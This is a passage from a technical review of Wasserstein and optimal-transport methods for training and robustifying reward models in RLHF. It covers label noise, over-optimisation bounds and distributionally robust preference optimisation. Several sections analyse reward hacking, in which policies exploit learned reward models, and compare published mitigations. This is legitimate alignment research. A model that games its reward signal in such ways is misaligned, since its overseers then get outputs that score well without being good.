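The training loss is the transport cost between the predicted and actual shares, where moving mass between two categories costs the difference between their rewards. Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. If a model predicts the 90% correctly but puts the other 10% in "not helpful, harmless", the loss is 0.1 · 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmful" instead, the loss is 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, is the same for both mistakes because it depends only on the probability assigned to the correct categories.

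This ground metric makes more sense than a distance between texts. For reinforcement learning, DPRM turns its prediction into a single score by averaging the six rewards, weighted by the predicted shares. The error in that average can't exceed the transport cost, by the same argument that proves the easy half of Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. A low training loss on a response therefore guarantees an accurate reward for that response. In the example, the correct average is 0.95 and the two models give 0.80 and 0.60, so the errors are exactly 0.15 and 0.35.

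The drawback is that the loss can't distinguish categories with the same reward. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of -1, so moving probability mass between them adds nothing to the loss. A model is therefore not penalized for confusing a useless answer with a dangerous but useful one, although most developers would want to know which it was.

Cross-entropy does not have this limitation, and it also recovers the right shares given enough data and a flexible enough network. The argument for transport distances depends on which errors remain when the fit is imperfect.

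#### How DPRM performed

Real data on how large groups of people judge the same answer are scarce, so Li, Zhang and colleagues used a commercial language model to simulate people with different backgrounds and label 24,000 responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and used it to train policies with PPO.

A test on unfamiliar inputs compared five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Human judges and seven simulated judges, such as a teacher and a politician, picked the best answer. The table gives each version's percentage of first places, which would be 20 if all five were equally good.

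| Reward model used to train the policy | Human judges | Range over seven simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 12.7-16.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 17.0 | 17.8-25.5 |
| DPRM, cross-entropy loss | 17.8 | 10.8-20.4 |
| DPRM, "Wasserstein" loss | 21.9 | 15.2-22.1 |
| DPRM, "optimal transport" loss | 29.7 | 24.6-31.3 |

The version of DPRM trained with the "optimal transport" loss came first with all eight judges. Its advantage over Bradley-Terry can't be attributed to the transport loss alone, because the Bradley-Terry model was trained on pairs of answers and DPRM on simulated opinions about single answers. The cross-entropy version of DPRM is a fairer comparison because it used the same labels. Human judges preferred the transport version over it by 29.7% to 17.8%.

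The result for the "Wasserstein" loss makes me less sure of this, though, so it needs a closer look.

The paper defines a Wasserstein distance as a root of a transport cost, so the two losses should be closely related. Yet with human judges their results differ by 7.8 points, almost twice the gap between the "Wasserstein" and cross-entropy versions. The "Wasserstein" version also did worse than Bradley-Terry with three of the seven simulated judges. Either small details of the loss matter a great deal or the results vary considerably between training runs, and repeated runs would be needed to tell which.

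Li, Zhang and colleagues also used the trained DPRM to estimate how people would judge the policies' answers. For the smallest policy (2.7 billion parameters), the estimated share of "helpful, harmless" verdicts was 24.2% after training on the Bradley-Terry model and 30.0% after training on the transport version. This is weak evidence, because a policy trained to score well with DPRM will tend to score well when DPRM is used to evaluate it.

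### A Wasserstein term for video rewards

*Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to video generators. Its data come from Video-Bench, in which four people rated each of 8,799 generated videos on nine aspects, such as motion and colour consistency. The method keeps a video's ratings if all four people agree, or if three agree and the fourth differs by at most one point. A scoring model trained on these videos then re-rates the rest.

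The reward model predicts a probability distribution over scores, and its loss has no Bradley-Terry term:

loss = mean squared error + λ · Wasserstein distance(predicted distribution, label)

Zhai and colleagues want the distribution to capture the variety of human opinion, but the label in this loss is a single point, so W1 is the average distance between the predicted scores and the label. If two people rate a video 2 and two rate it 4, the label is 3. A prediction with half its mass at 2 and half at 4 matches the four ratings, but its W1 from the label is 1, while a prediction with all its mass at 3 has a W1 of 0. The Wasserstein term therefore favors confident predictions even where people disagree. DPRM avoids this by keeping the whole distribution of opinions as its target.

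Using the calibrated ratings instead of the raw ones raised the average quality score of three video generators by 1.4 to 2.1 points after fine-tuning. That comparison changes the labels, so it measures the benefit of cleaning the data rather than the effect of the Wasserstein term.

### How the designs compare

| Method | Distributions compared | Use of the transport cost | Bradley-Terry loss | Tests |
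|---|---|---|---|---|
| APLOT | Chosen and rejected responses in a batch | Sets a target for each margin | Kept, with the target subtracted | Ranking accuracy, label noise, best-of-N, PPO |
| DPRM | Predicted and simulated opinions of one response | Minimised | Replaced | Judges' choices among five policies |
| Video reward model | Predicted scores and one calibrated label | Minimised, alongside squared error | Not used | Quality of videos from fine-tuned generators |

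None of the three maximises a Wasserstein distance between chosen and rejected responses. Only APLOT compares those two groups, and its cost function isn't a distance. AOT, which sorts the scores of the two groups, resembles the critic objective more closely, but it trains a policy directly.

All these results come from the groups that proposed the methods. APLOT would be the most useful method to replicate, because its code is public and the missing controls need little compute: a Bradley-Terry baseline with identical settings, a fixed target margin with the same average size as APLOT's, and several random seeds for each. If the fixed target did equally well, the gains would come from training for larger margins, and the transport plan would be unnecessary.

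## Does a Wasserstein objective tolerate wrong preference labels?

The critic objective tolerates purely random errors, but it then needs more data. Suppose each recorded preference has the same probability p of being the wrong way round, independently of the others. A pair with margin m contributes m to the objective with probability 1 - p and -m with probability p, so its expected contribution is

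(1 - p) · m - p · m = (1 - 2p) · m

Flipping each label with probability p multiplies every pair's expected contribution to the objective by 1 - 2p, and the Lipschitz constraint doesn't involve the labels. If p is below one half, the scorer that is best on clean labels is therefore also best, on average, on noisy ones. Flips mix a fraction p of each distribution into the other, which multiplies W1 by 1 - 2p and leaves the Kantorovich potential unchanged.

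At p = 0.3 the factor is 0.4, so measuring the average margin with the same relative precision takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many comparisons, if the spread of the margins stays the same. But flips also increase the spread. If the clean margins have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, flips raise the variance from 1 to 1.84, and the developer needs 11.5 times as many comparisons. A very flexible critic could need far more, because it can also fit chance differences between the two samples.

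The result is slightly less exact with a soft gradient penalty. Shrinking the difference in means to 0.4 times its original size has the same effect as raising the penalty weight λ from 10 to 25, so the best scorer changes a little unless the developer lowers λ to 4.

### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved the same result for two-class classification with a loss of 1 - margin in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. They called it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - margin), without the floor at zero. A preference pair fits their setting if its features are the chosen hidden state minus the rejected one. The average unhinged loss is then 1 minus the critic objective.

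The proof relies on the unhinged losses at m and -m always adding up to 2, so random flips only rescale the average loss and add a constant. For the logistic loss, the sum is 1.39 at m = 0 and 4.04 at m = 4, so flips add more to the average loss on pairs with wide margins. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a straight line is the only convex loss for which this sum is constant. If a convex loss and its mirror image add up to a constant, the loss must also be concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave.

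The theorem requires the same flip rate, below one half, for every example, and a limit on the scores, which the critic also needs. If the limit is on the length of a linear scorer's weight vector, the solution is the same as the linear critic's. However, incomplete optimisation on noisy labels leaves a larger gap on clean ones. At p = 0.3, a scorer whose expected noisy loss is 0.1 above the minimum is 0.25 above the minimum on clean labels.

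### What random flips do to the logistic loss

Consider one pair where everyone truly prefers A. With clean labels, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If 30% of the labels flip, the best margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A still scores higher than B, but differences between strong and very strong preferences almost disappear:

| True preference for A | Best margin, clean labels | Recorded preference for A | Best margin, 30% flipped |
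|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66.0% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

A developer can't fully correct this by lowering β, because that stretches all margins by the same factor.

These margins apply when the network can fit each pair separately. With a simpler scorer, random label flips can also change how it ranks the responses. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied convex losses that decrease smoothly towards zero as the margin grows, a family that includes the logistic loss. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and one half, they construct four examples that a linear scorer can classify perfectly, but a linear scorer trained to minimise the loss on noisy labels gets two of them wrong, even with more data.

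Their construction can be translated into four preference comparisons, in which the chosen hidden state minus the rejected one is (1, 0) once, (0.05, 0.25) once and (0.05, -0.05) twice. A head that uses only the first feature ranks all four pairs correctly. With 30% of labels flipped, the logistic loss gives weights of about (0.97, 1.71) and a margin of -0.04 on the last two pairs. A larger first weight would add a large loss whenever the first comparison's label flips, so the head uses the second feature to rank the (0.05, 0.25) pair correctly and misranks the last two. The linear critic's weights are (0.99, 0.13) at any flip rate below one half, and all four margins are positive.

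Van Rooyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a version of this dataset, with 800 examples per run and 125 runs. At 40% noise, the average error was 0% with the unhinged loss, 42% with the hinge loss and 22% with a nonconvex variant of the logistic loss. Their results on real data show that this robustness can come with higher error on clean labels. On one dataset, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% both with clean labels and with 20% of labels flipped, while the hinge loss's error rose from 5% to 21%.

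The theorem only guarantees that noise makes the result no worse, so a loss can be robust in this sense and still be inaccurate, as Long and Servedio (2021) argue in *The perils of being unhinged*. They moved the points so that the unhinged loss gets half of them wrong even with clean labels. For preferences, the differences could be (1, 0), (0.05, 0.999) and two copies of (0.05, -0.1). The linear critic gives the last two pairs a margin of -0.016, so it ranks them incorrectly. The logistic loss ranks all four pairs correctly with clean labels, but it gets the same two wrong with 30% noise.

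The logistic loss is less fragile with a richer network. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the 2009 result to the restriction to linear scorers, not the loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already shown that with an unrestricted scorer and unlimited data, every standard classification loss tolerates symmetric noise, because a majority preference is still a majority after the flips. A linear head on a frozen language model is closer to the 2009 setting than a fully trained reward model is. But these theorems don't cover limited data, where a fully trained model can memorise wrong labels.

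Strong regularisation also makes the two objectives behave more alike. It keeps margins near 0, where the logistic curve is almost the straight line log 2 - margin/2. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a heavy enough penalty on squared weights brings the logistic solution's direction as close as desired to the unhinged solution's. A developer could therefore get much of the critic's tolerance of wrong labels by heavily regularising a linear Bradley-Terry head, but the head would also take on the critic's weaknesses.

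### When some pairs are noisier than others

If pair i has its own flip probability p_i, its margin enters the expected critic objective with weight 1 - 2p_i. Pairs with less reliable labels therefore count for less, which can change the optimal critic. Suppose half the comparisons are clear, with a feature difference of (2, -0.5), and half are subtle, with a difference of (-1, 1.5). With clean labels, the linear critic weights both features equally and ranks both kinds of pair correctly. Now suppose labels flip for 5% of clear pairs and 40% of subtle ones. The weights become 0.9 and 0.2, the critic's direction changes to (0.996, -0.093), and it ranks the subtle pairs incorrectly, with a margin of -1.14.

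This error remains with unlimited data, even though most labels are correct for both kinds of pair. The logistic loss ranks both kinds correctly here, with margins of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, because two weights are enough to fit the two margins separately.

Wrong labels are probably usually concentrated on close pairs, since even the Bradley-Terry model implies more errors there. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats errors concentrated on ambiguous cases as more realistic than uniform ones. Its experiments use labels that record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, and flip them more often when the two strengths are similar. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also lets the flip probability depend on the content and on how the two responses relate, but attributes the flips to outside causes such as distraction or deliberate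 tampering.

Annotators also differ in reliability. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, a common model multiplies the true margin by a reliability factor for each annotator. On a pair with a true margin of 2, an annotator with factor 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with factor 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. One factor per person may not be enough, because the same annotator can be reliable on some types of prompt and unreliable on others. If less reliable annotators label most of the medical questions, for example, the critic gives those questions less weight.

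Measured noise rates vary widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool for finding labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The last two figures are probably not true error rates, because a classifier also disagrees with labels when it can't predict people's preferences, and a decent answer that loses to a better one may look mislabelled when judged alone. If 39% of labels really were flipped at random, training would need about 21 times as much data, by the simple estimate above.

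Some uneven noise does no more harm than uniform noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers error rates that depend on whether the first or the second answer is better. If annotators err 10% of the time when the first is better and 30% when the second is, and the two answers appear in random order, the effect is the same as a 20% flip rate everywhere. The paper also mentions annotators who favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Random ordering doesn't help there, because all the errors fall on pairs where GPT-3.5 gave the better answer.

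Bias does the most damage when it produces wrong labels for most pairs of some type. If 70% of annotators choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, the weight 1 - 2p_i is -0.4, so the critic learns to score the wrong answer higher. The logistic loss has the same effect, with a margin of -0.85 for the correct answer. Nobody can detect the mistake from the labels alone, because they would be the same if 70% of annotators had good reasons for their choice.

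### SelectiveRM: leaving suspect labels out

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses transport to decide which labels to ignore. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, under the title *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*. It trains on single responses labelled good or bad and has no chosen and rejected distributions to separate. Each training step goes as follows:

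1. Compute an embedding of every response in the batch with a frozen language model.
2. Predict a reward for every response.
3. For every combination of a recorded label i and a predicted reward j, add the squared distance between their responses' embeddings to the prediction loss, which is low when the reward agrees with the label.
4. Find the cheapest plan that matches labels with predictions but moves only a fraction κ of the mass.
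5. Update the reward model on the matched combinations, weighted by their mass.

Moving all the mass gives what Pan and colleagues call the joint consistency discrepancy, in which every label must be matched, including the wrong ones. If only part of the mass is moved, the labels with the highest matching loss can be left out. Suppose a batch has three nearly identical good answers, one of them mislabelled as bad, and a very different bad answer with the right label. The model predicts a 90% chance of "good" for the first three and 10% for the last. With cross-entropy, the loss for matching each correct label is about 0.11, while the loss for matching the wrong label is at least 2.30. When only 75% of the mass is moved (κ = 0.75), the plan leaves out the wrong label.

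A correct label can also look wrong. The buggy program in the earlier example was almost identical to a good one, so its "bad" label conflicts with its neighbours and would be hard to match. Systematic bias causes a related problem, because if most long wrong answers are labelled "good", the few labelled correctly are the outliers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels agreeing better with similar responses than wrong labels do.

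#### The risk bound

With all the mass moved, the theoretical guarantee is

loss on true labels ≤ transport cost + (average flip probability) · (largest possible loss)

The proof compares a response's predicted reward with the prediction matched to its label, then that prediction with the recorded label, and finally the recorded label with the true label. A Lipschitz condition on the reward model bounds the first step. The transport cost covers the first two steps, and the bound's last term accounts for wrong labels. With partial transport, the same bound holds only for the responses the plan keeps. The last term is smaller if the plan discards mostly wrong labels, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

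The proof also assumes that the loss is symmetric, bounded and satisfies the triangle inequality. The experiments use binary cross-entropy, which has none of these properties in general, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't directly apply to the version Pan and colleagues tested.

#### How SelectiveRM performed

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and left the test labels clean. All methods trained a small network on embeddings from the same frozen reward model. They compared SelectiveRM with ordinary cross-entropy and 15 methods for learning from noisy labels. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the strongest of those 15, CSGN (which models how labels become corrupted) and ILDE (which smooths labels), and for simplified versions of SelectiveRM.

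| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| CSGN | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport, no embeddings in the cost | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| Full transport, embeddings in the cost | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport, no embeddings in the cost | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

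SelectiveRM has the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE is small, and the results have no error bars. On HelpSteer, ILDE has a lower mean absolute error (0.077 versus 0.087).

Partial transport without embeddings achieves 84% to 90% of SelectiveRM's improvement over cross-entropy, which suggests that the robustness comes mostly from discarding labels. However, as described, the versions without embeddings can match any label with any prediction, so their objective doesn't indicate which responses are good. Their full-transport version still explained 68% of the variance on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 64% for ordinary cross-entropy. The code may do something that the formulas leave out, which makes it harder to say how much each component contributes.

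Lowering the noise to 5% changed SelectiveRM's error only modestly, to 0.056 on HelpSteer and 0.052 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method also worked when good and bad labels had different flip rates (10% and 20%, in either order). However, these rates depended only on the label. The paper is motivated by noise that varies with the response, but its experiments don't show how well the method works when errors are concentrated on difficult answers. The best κ was close to the share of correct labels, which a developer has to estimate. Pan and colleagues estimated it with Cleanlab.

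They also trained two 7-billion-parameter policies on the resulting rewards and had DeepSeek-V3 judge their answers to harmful requests. Replacing the cross-entropy reward model with SelectiveRM raised the Qwen2.5 policy's share of safe answers from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT, and from 65.8% to 68.4% on DAN. The Llama 2 policy's share rose by 1.2 to 3.6 points.

None of this is evidence for the critic objective, which keeps all suspect labels instead of discarding them and relies on random errors cancelling out.

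### Correcting the logistic loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the Bradley-Terry loss directly. Write L(m) for the logistic loss at margin m. Van Rooyen and colleagues give a general correction from earlier work, which here becomes

corrected loss = ((1 - p) · L(m) - p · L(-m)) / (1 - 2p)

Its expected value on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. Because L(-m) = L(m) + m, it simplifies to

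corrected loss = L(m) - p/(1 - 2p) · m

The correction therefore adds the critic's linear term, which favours wide margins, to the Bradley-Terry loss. The weight on this term is 0.125 at 10% noise and 0.75 at 30%, and it grows without limit as p approaches one half. Like the critic, the corrected loss needs a limit on the scores, because a network that memorises its training labels could otherwise keep lowering the loss by widening the margins, including those of wrongly labelled pairs.

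Label smoothing does the opposite. It treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong, which gives

smoothed loss = (1 - ε) · L(m) + ε · L(-m) = L(m) + ε · m

This penalises wide margins. It can stop a network from becoming overconfident about wrong labels, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. With 30% noise and ε = 0.1, the best margin for a unanimous preference falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

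Nishimori and colleagues describe several methods that apply such ideas to direct preference optimisation. Robust DPO uses a known flip rate to correct the loss, while ROPO filters out suspect samples and regularises the rest. Their own method, SymPO, replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one, so it doesn't need the flip rate. They also prove that if a reward ranks responses correctly, and the responses aren't all equally good, the resulting policy has a higher average true reward than the reference policy.

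However, the critic's linear loss doesn't always give such a ranking. In the earlier three-answer example, A and B both win more often than they lose. If the only constraint is that scores lie between -1 and 1, the linear loss gives both a score of 1, even though people prefer A to B. The sigmoid loss, sigmoid(-margin), is also symmetric but levels off at wide margins, so training with it is less likely to sacrifice one pair to widen another's margin.

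To handle noise that varies between pairs, *When Human Preferences Flip* trains a small network alongside the policy to estimate each pair's flip probability. In the corrected loss above, each pair would then have its own linear weight. But a recorded preference of 60% could mean that people are nearly indifferent, or that they all agree and 40% of the labels are wrong. Telling these apart requires information beyond these labels, such as repeated judgements by the same annotators, a set of carefully checked comparisons, or an assumption about which features of a pair cause mistakes.

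## Does a Wasserstein-trained reward hold up when a model is optimised against it?

As a policy trains, its responses become less like the ones its reward model learned from, so the reward model's errors can grow. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast they grow, provided that true quality also changes smoothly. Suppose the learned reward r has Lipschitz constant L and the true reward r* has constant K in the same ground metric. Write e = r - r* for the error. For any two responses a and b,

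|e(a) - e(b)| ≤ |r(a) - r(b)| + |r*(a) - r*(b)| ≤ (L + K) · d(a, b)

Averaging this over the cheapest transport plan from the training responses, chosen and rejected together, to the policy's responses gives

change in mean error ≤ (L + K) · W1(policy, training data)

With L = K = 1 and a distance of 0.3, the mean error can change by at most 0.6. If the reward model overrates the training responses by an average of 0.1, it overrates the policy's responses by an average of at most 0.7.

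This bound comes from the constraint, not the critic objective. A linear head on frozen hidden states has Lipschitz constant |w| whichever loss trained it, so a Bradley-Terry head with the same limit on |w| has the same bound.

### What the bound leaves open

A limit on error growth doesn't guarantee that the policy improves. In the example, the score can rise by at most L · 0.3 = 0.3 and the error may grow by 0.6, so the best available guarantee is that true quality falls by no more than 0.3. K = 1 already guarantees that without any constraint on the learned reward. The same holds for every L, K and distance, because the score can never rise by more than L · W1. A developer who maximised the guaranteed improvement would therefore leave the policy unchanged.

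Over-optimisation can also happen well within the bound. Suppose all the training responses are at 0 on a line and the learned reward is r(z) = z. The true reward matches it up to z = 0.1, then falls at the same rate. When the policy reaches 0.3, the learned reward has risen to 0.3, but the true reward has fallen to -0.1. The error has grown by 0.4, less than the 0.6 the bound allows.

What the constraint does prevent is a narrow spike in the score. The usual KL penalty offers less protection here, as a bound in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* helps to show. Wang and colleagues prove that, for every λ > 0,

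mean |error| under the policy ≤ (1/λ) · (KL(policy, reference) + log of the mean of exp(λ · |error|) under the reference)

This bound requires no distance between texts, but it does not prevent rare errors from becoming common. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of the reference policy's responses by 4 points and scores the rest correctly, so the mean error is 0.04. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 from the reference can produce the overrated responses 36% of the time, which raises the mean error to 1.43. With the best choice of λ, the bound equals this value exactly. If each overrated response were 0.1 away from a correctly scored one, Lipschitz constants of 1 would have limited its error to 0.2.

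### Where the premises fail

True quality often changes sharply between similar responses. Deleting "not" from "You should not take these two drugs together" can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. In the earlier example, a good program and a nearly identical copy with a serious bug have true rewards of 2 and -2. If their embeddings are 0.05 apart, K is at least 80. The bound at a distance of 0.3 then becomes 24.3, which is useless when the true rewards differ by only 4. A learned reward with L = 1 can separate the two programs by at most 0.05, so its error on at least one of them must be 1.975 or more. Lowering L increases this minimum error.

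The ground metric may also miss differences in quality. If two responses of different quality have the same embedding, no finite K exists. But there is some evidence that a suitable metric can help. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues used InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a representation that keeps information about the preference label and discards other information about the text. They measured how far responses lay from those of the policy before reinforcement learning, scaling each direction by its normal spread. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently appeared as outliers.

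If exploitative responses are far away, nearby ones are mostly safe, as a distance-based argument requires. But this can only be shown for exploits that the judge recognises. InfoRM's representation also comes from a different training objective, and an off-the-shelf embedding may not behave the same way.

The constraints used in practice may also fail on the responses the policy learns to produce. A gradient penalty is applied at points between chosen and rejected hidden states, so nothing keeps the slope near 1 outside that region. If the slope there is 5, moving 0.3 further out can raise the score by 1.5. Spectral normalisation limits the head's slope everywhere in the space of hidden states, but as explained earlier, it does little to limit slopes with respect to the text if the language model is also trained.

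### Do regularised reward models resist over-optimisation?

Gao and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of over-optimisation in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, Gao's team trained policies on a proxy reward model and measured true quality with a stronger "gold" reward model. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

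Several later methods change the reward model to delay or prevent the fall, including ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, and InfoRM. Wang and colleagues compared some of these methods in 2026, using prompts from HH-RLHF and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's largest gold-score improvement over the initial policy, with the proxy's improvement and the KL divergence at that point. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

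| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at peak | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO (discourages unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |

None of the four remedies reached the peak gold score of plain PPO or GRPO. InfoRM's gold score peaked latest, at a KL of 44.7, but its peak was the lowest in the table, so a later peak doesn't mean a better policy. By contrast, Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM consistently improves on a standard reward model when GPT-4 compares the resulting policies.

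The conflict may come from the different models and judges, or from each group having more experience with its own method. The gold model is itself a learned reward model, and Wang and colleagues report the peaks without their spread over the five random seeds. Their runs had no KL penalty in the training loss, so the comparison leaves out the most common safeguard. It does show that regularising a reward model does not guarantee a better result, even when the regulariser is designed specifically to reduce over-optimisation.

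Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier evidence that policies still exploit a misleading feature if every member of an ensemble rewards it. An ensemble of critics trained with the same ground metric could share errors in this way, since the metric would push them all towards the same wrong ranking.

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and adjust the policy's updates instead. Their method, SignCert-PO, starts from a response's advantage, which is its score minus the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. For a linear head, the smallest change to the weights that can flip the sign is

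radius = |advantage| / distance from the response's hidden state to the group's mean

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 - ε/radius. Suppose two responses both score 0.4 above average, but the first response's hidden state is 0.5 from the mean and the second's is 4 away. Their radii are 0.8 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.75 and -1, so the update makes the second response less likely even though it scored above average.

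The radius is also the slope of the score between the group's mean and the response, so SignCert-PO treats responses as less reliable when their scores change little over a long distance. A Lipschitz constraint limits steep slopes but doesn't address shallow ones. In most of Ono and colleagues' settings on summarisation and instruction-following tasks, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate as judged by a gold reward model. The baselines included BSPO and an ensemble.

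### A ball around the preference data

Zhu and colleagues classify uses of optimal transport in reinforcement learning by role, such as reward signal, ambiguity set or regulariser. A critic-trained reward model would supply the reward signal. An ambiguity set, often called a Wasserstein ball, contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of an observed one. Distributionally robust methods train for the worst case in such a set.

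Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, place the ball around the preference data, because users may have different preferences from the people who labelled it. Their method, WDPO, trains a policy to minimise the DPO loss on the worst dataset in the ball. Searching over all such datasets is impractical, so they use an approximation. If an example shifts slightly, its loss rises by at most about the slope of the loss times the size of the shift. They therefore add a penalty to the DPO loss:

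ρ · square root of the mean of (gradient length of the loss)²

The gradient is with respect to the example, and ρ plays the role of the ball's radius.

WDPO's penalty resembles the critic's gradient penalty but acts on the loss instead of the score. The logistic loss is nearly flat at large positive margins, so the penalty hardly limits the slope of the implicit reward around pairs the policy already ranks confidently.

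Xu and colleagues' theory also gives a weaker statistical guarantee for robust training. For a simplified class of policies, their bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/4), where n is the amount of data, compared with n^(-1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They leave open whether a better proof could improve the rate.

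One experiment trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it with increasing weight on anger. DPO got worse as the preferences shifted, while WDPO stayed stable. Another experiment trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on six benchmarks. With 3 billion parameters, WDPO scored 0.62 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against 0.55 for DPO. On maths, WDPO scored 0.06 and DPO scored 0.08. The two methods scored within 0.01 of each other on the remaining four benchmarks.

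KLDPO, a variant that replaces the Wasserstein ball with a KL ball, did better on both tests, with 0.74 on IFEval and 0.19 on maths. It gives more weight to examples with a high loss and uses no distance between texts, so the benefit of robust training didn't depend on transport geometry here. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work, so these results concern changing preferences, not over-optimisation.

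The critic objective is already somewhat robust to shifts in the data. If the chosen and rejected distributions each move by a Wasserstein distance of ε, the objective for a fixed scorer with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most 2Lε. This limits how much the average margin can change, but the scorer can still rank individual responses incorrectly.

#### Robust margins and self-annotation

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, put the ball around the distribution of margins, so they need no distance between texts. They treat training as a game in which an adversary shifts the margins by up to ε on average and the policy prepares for the worst shift. If the margins can take any value, the solution is surprisingly simple:

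worst average logistic loss = ordinary average logistic loss + ε

The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so a shift of ε can't raise the average loss by more than ε. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to that limit by lowering a tiny share of the margins by a very large amount. For example, moving 0.1% of the margins from 2 to -98 is a shift of ε = 0.1 and raises the average loss by 0.098.

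But the added ε is the same for every policy, so the robust objective and ordinary DPO have the same optimum. Chu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by restricting the margins to a window, usually close to the observed range, then computing a worst-case distribution within that window and using it to reweight the training pairs.

They also prove that the robust policy's regret (its shortfall from the best policy) is at most 2ε anywhere in the ball. As printed, however, the theorem has little content, because it measures performance by the mean of log sigmoid(margin) under a given distribution of margins. Once that distribution is fixed, every policy has the same performance, so the regret is always zero.

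The experiments start with 2,000 human comparisons, about a thirtieth of the usual number. The policy then generates and ranks its own answers to new prompts over three rounds, and Chu and colleagues report strong win rates against GPT-4. A policy that labels its own data can reinforce its mistakes, so downweighting doubtful pairs may well help. But the main result combines self-annotation with robust reweighting, so it can't be credited to the Wasserstein ball alone.

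### A ball around the reward

Wang and colleagues address over-optimisation more directly by placing the ball around the learned reward. Since the centre is a single reward function, the Wasserstein condition simply requires that, for each prompt, the plausible rewards differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total across all responses. This allows the whole error to fall on one response, creating the kind of spike that a Lipschitz constraint rules out.

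Standard robust optimisation maximises the policy's worst plausible reward. Wang and colleagues instead minimise its worst regret, which here means its shortfall from the policy that would have been best under the same plausible reward. That regret is

δ + max over i of (r_i - δ · π_i) - mean score of the policy

where π_i is the probability of response i. Suppose three responses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 1. Always choosing the top response has a worst regret of 0.8, because the second one might really be worth 1.8. The best policy gives the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, which lowers the worst regret to 0.48. Standard robust optimisation splits the probability evenly between them, ignoring the difference in their scores.

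This policy can't be computed directly because a language model has too many possible responses. The training algorithm, a modification of GRPO, instead adds a bonus to sampled responses that score well but have low probability. In the version that worked best, the bonus is spread smoothly over the sampled group, and δ increases as the policy moves away from the reference.

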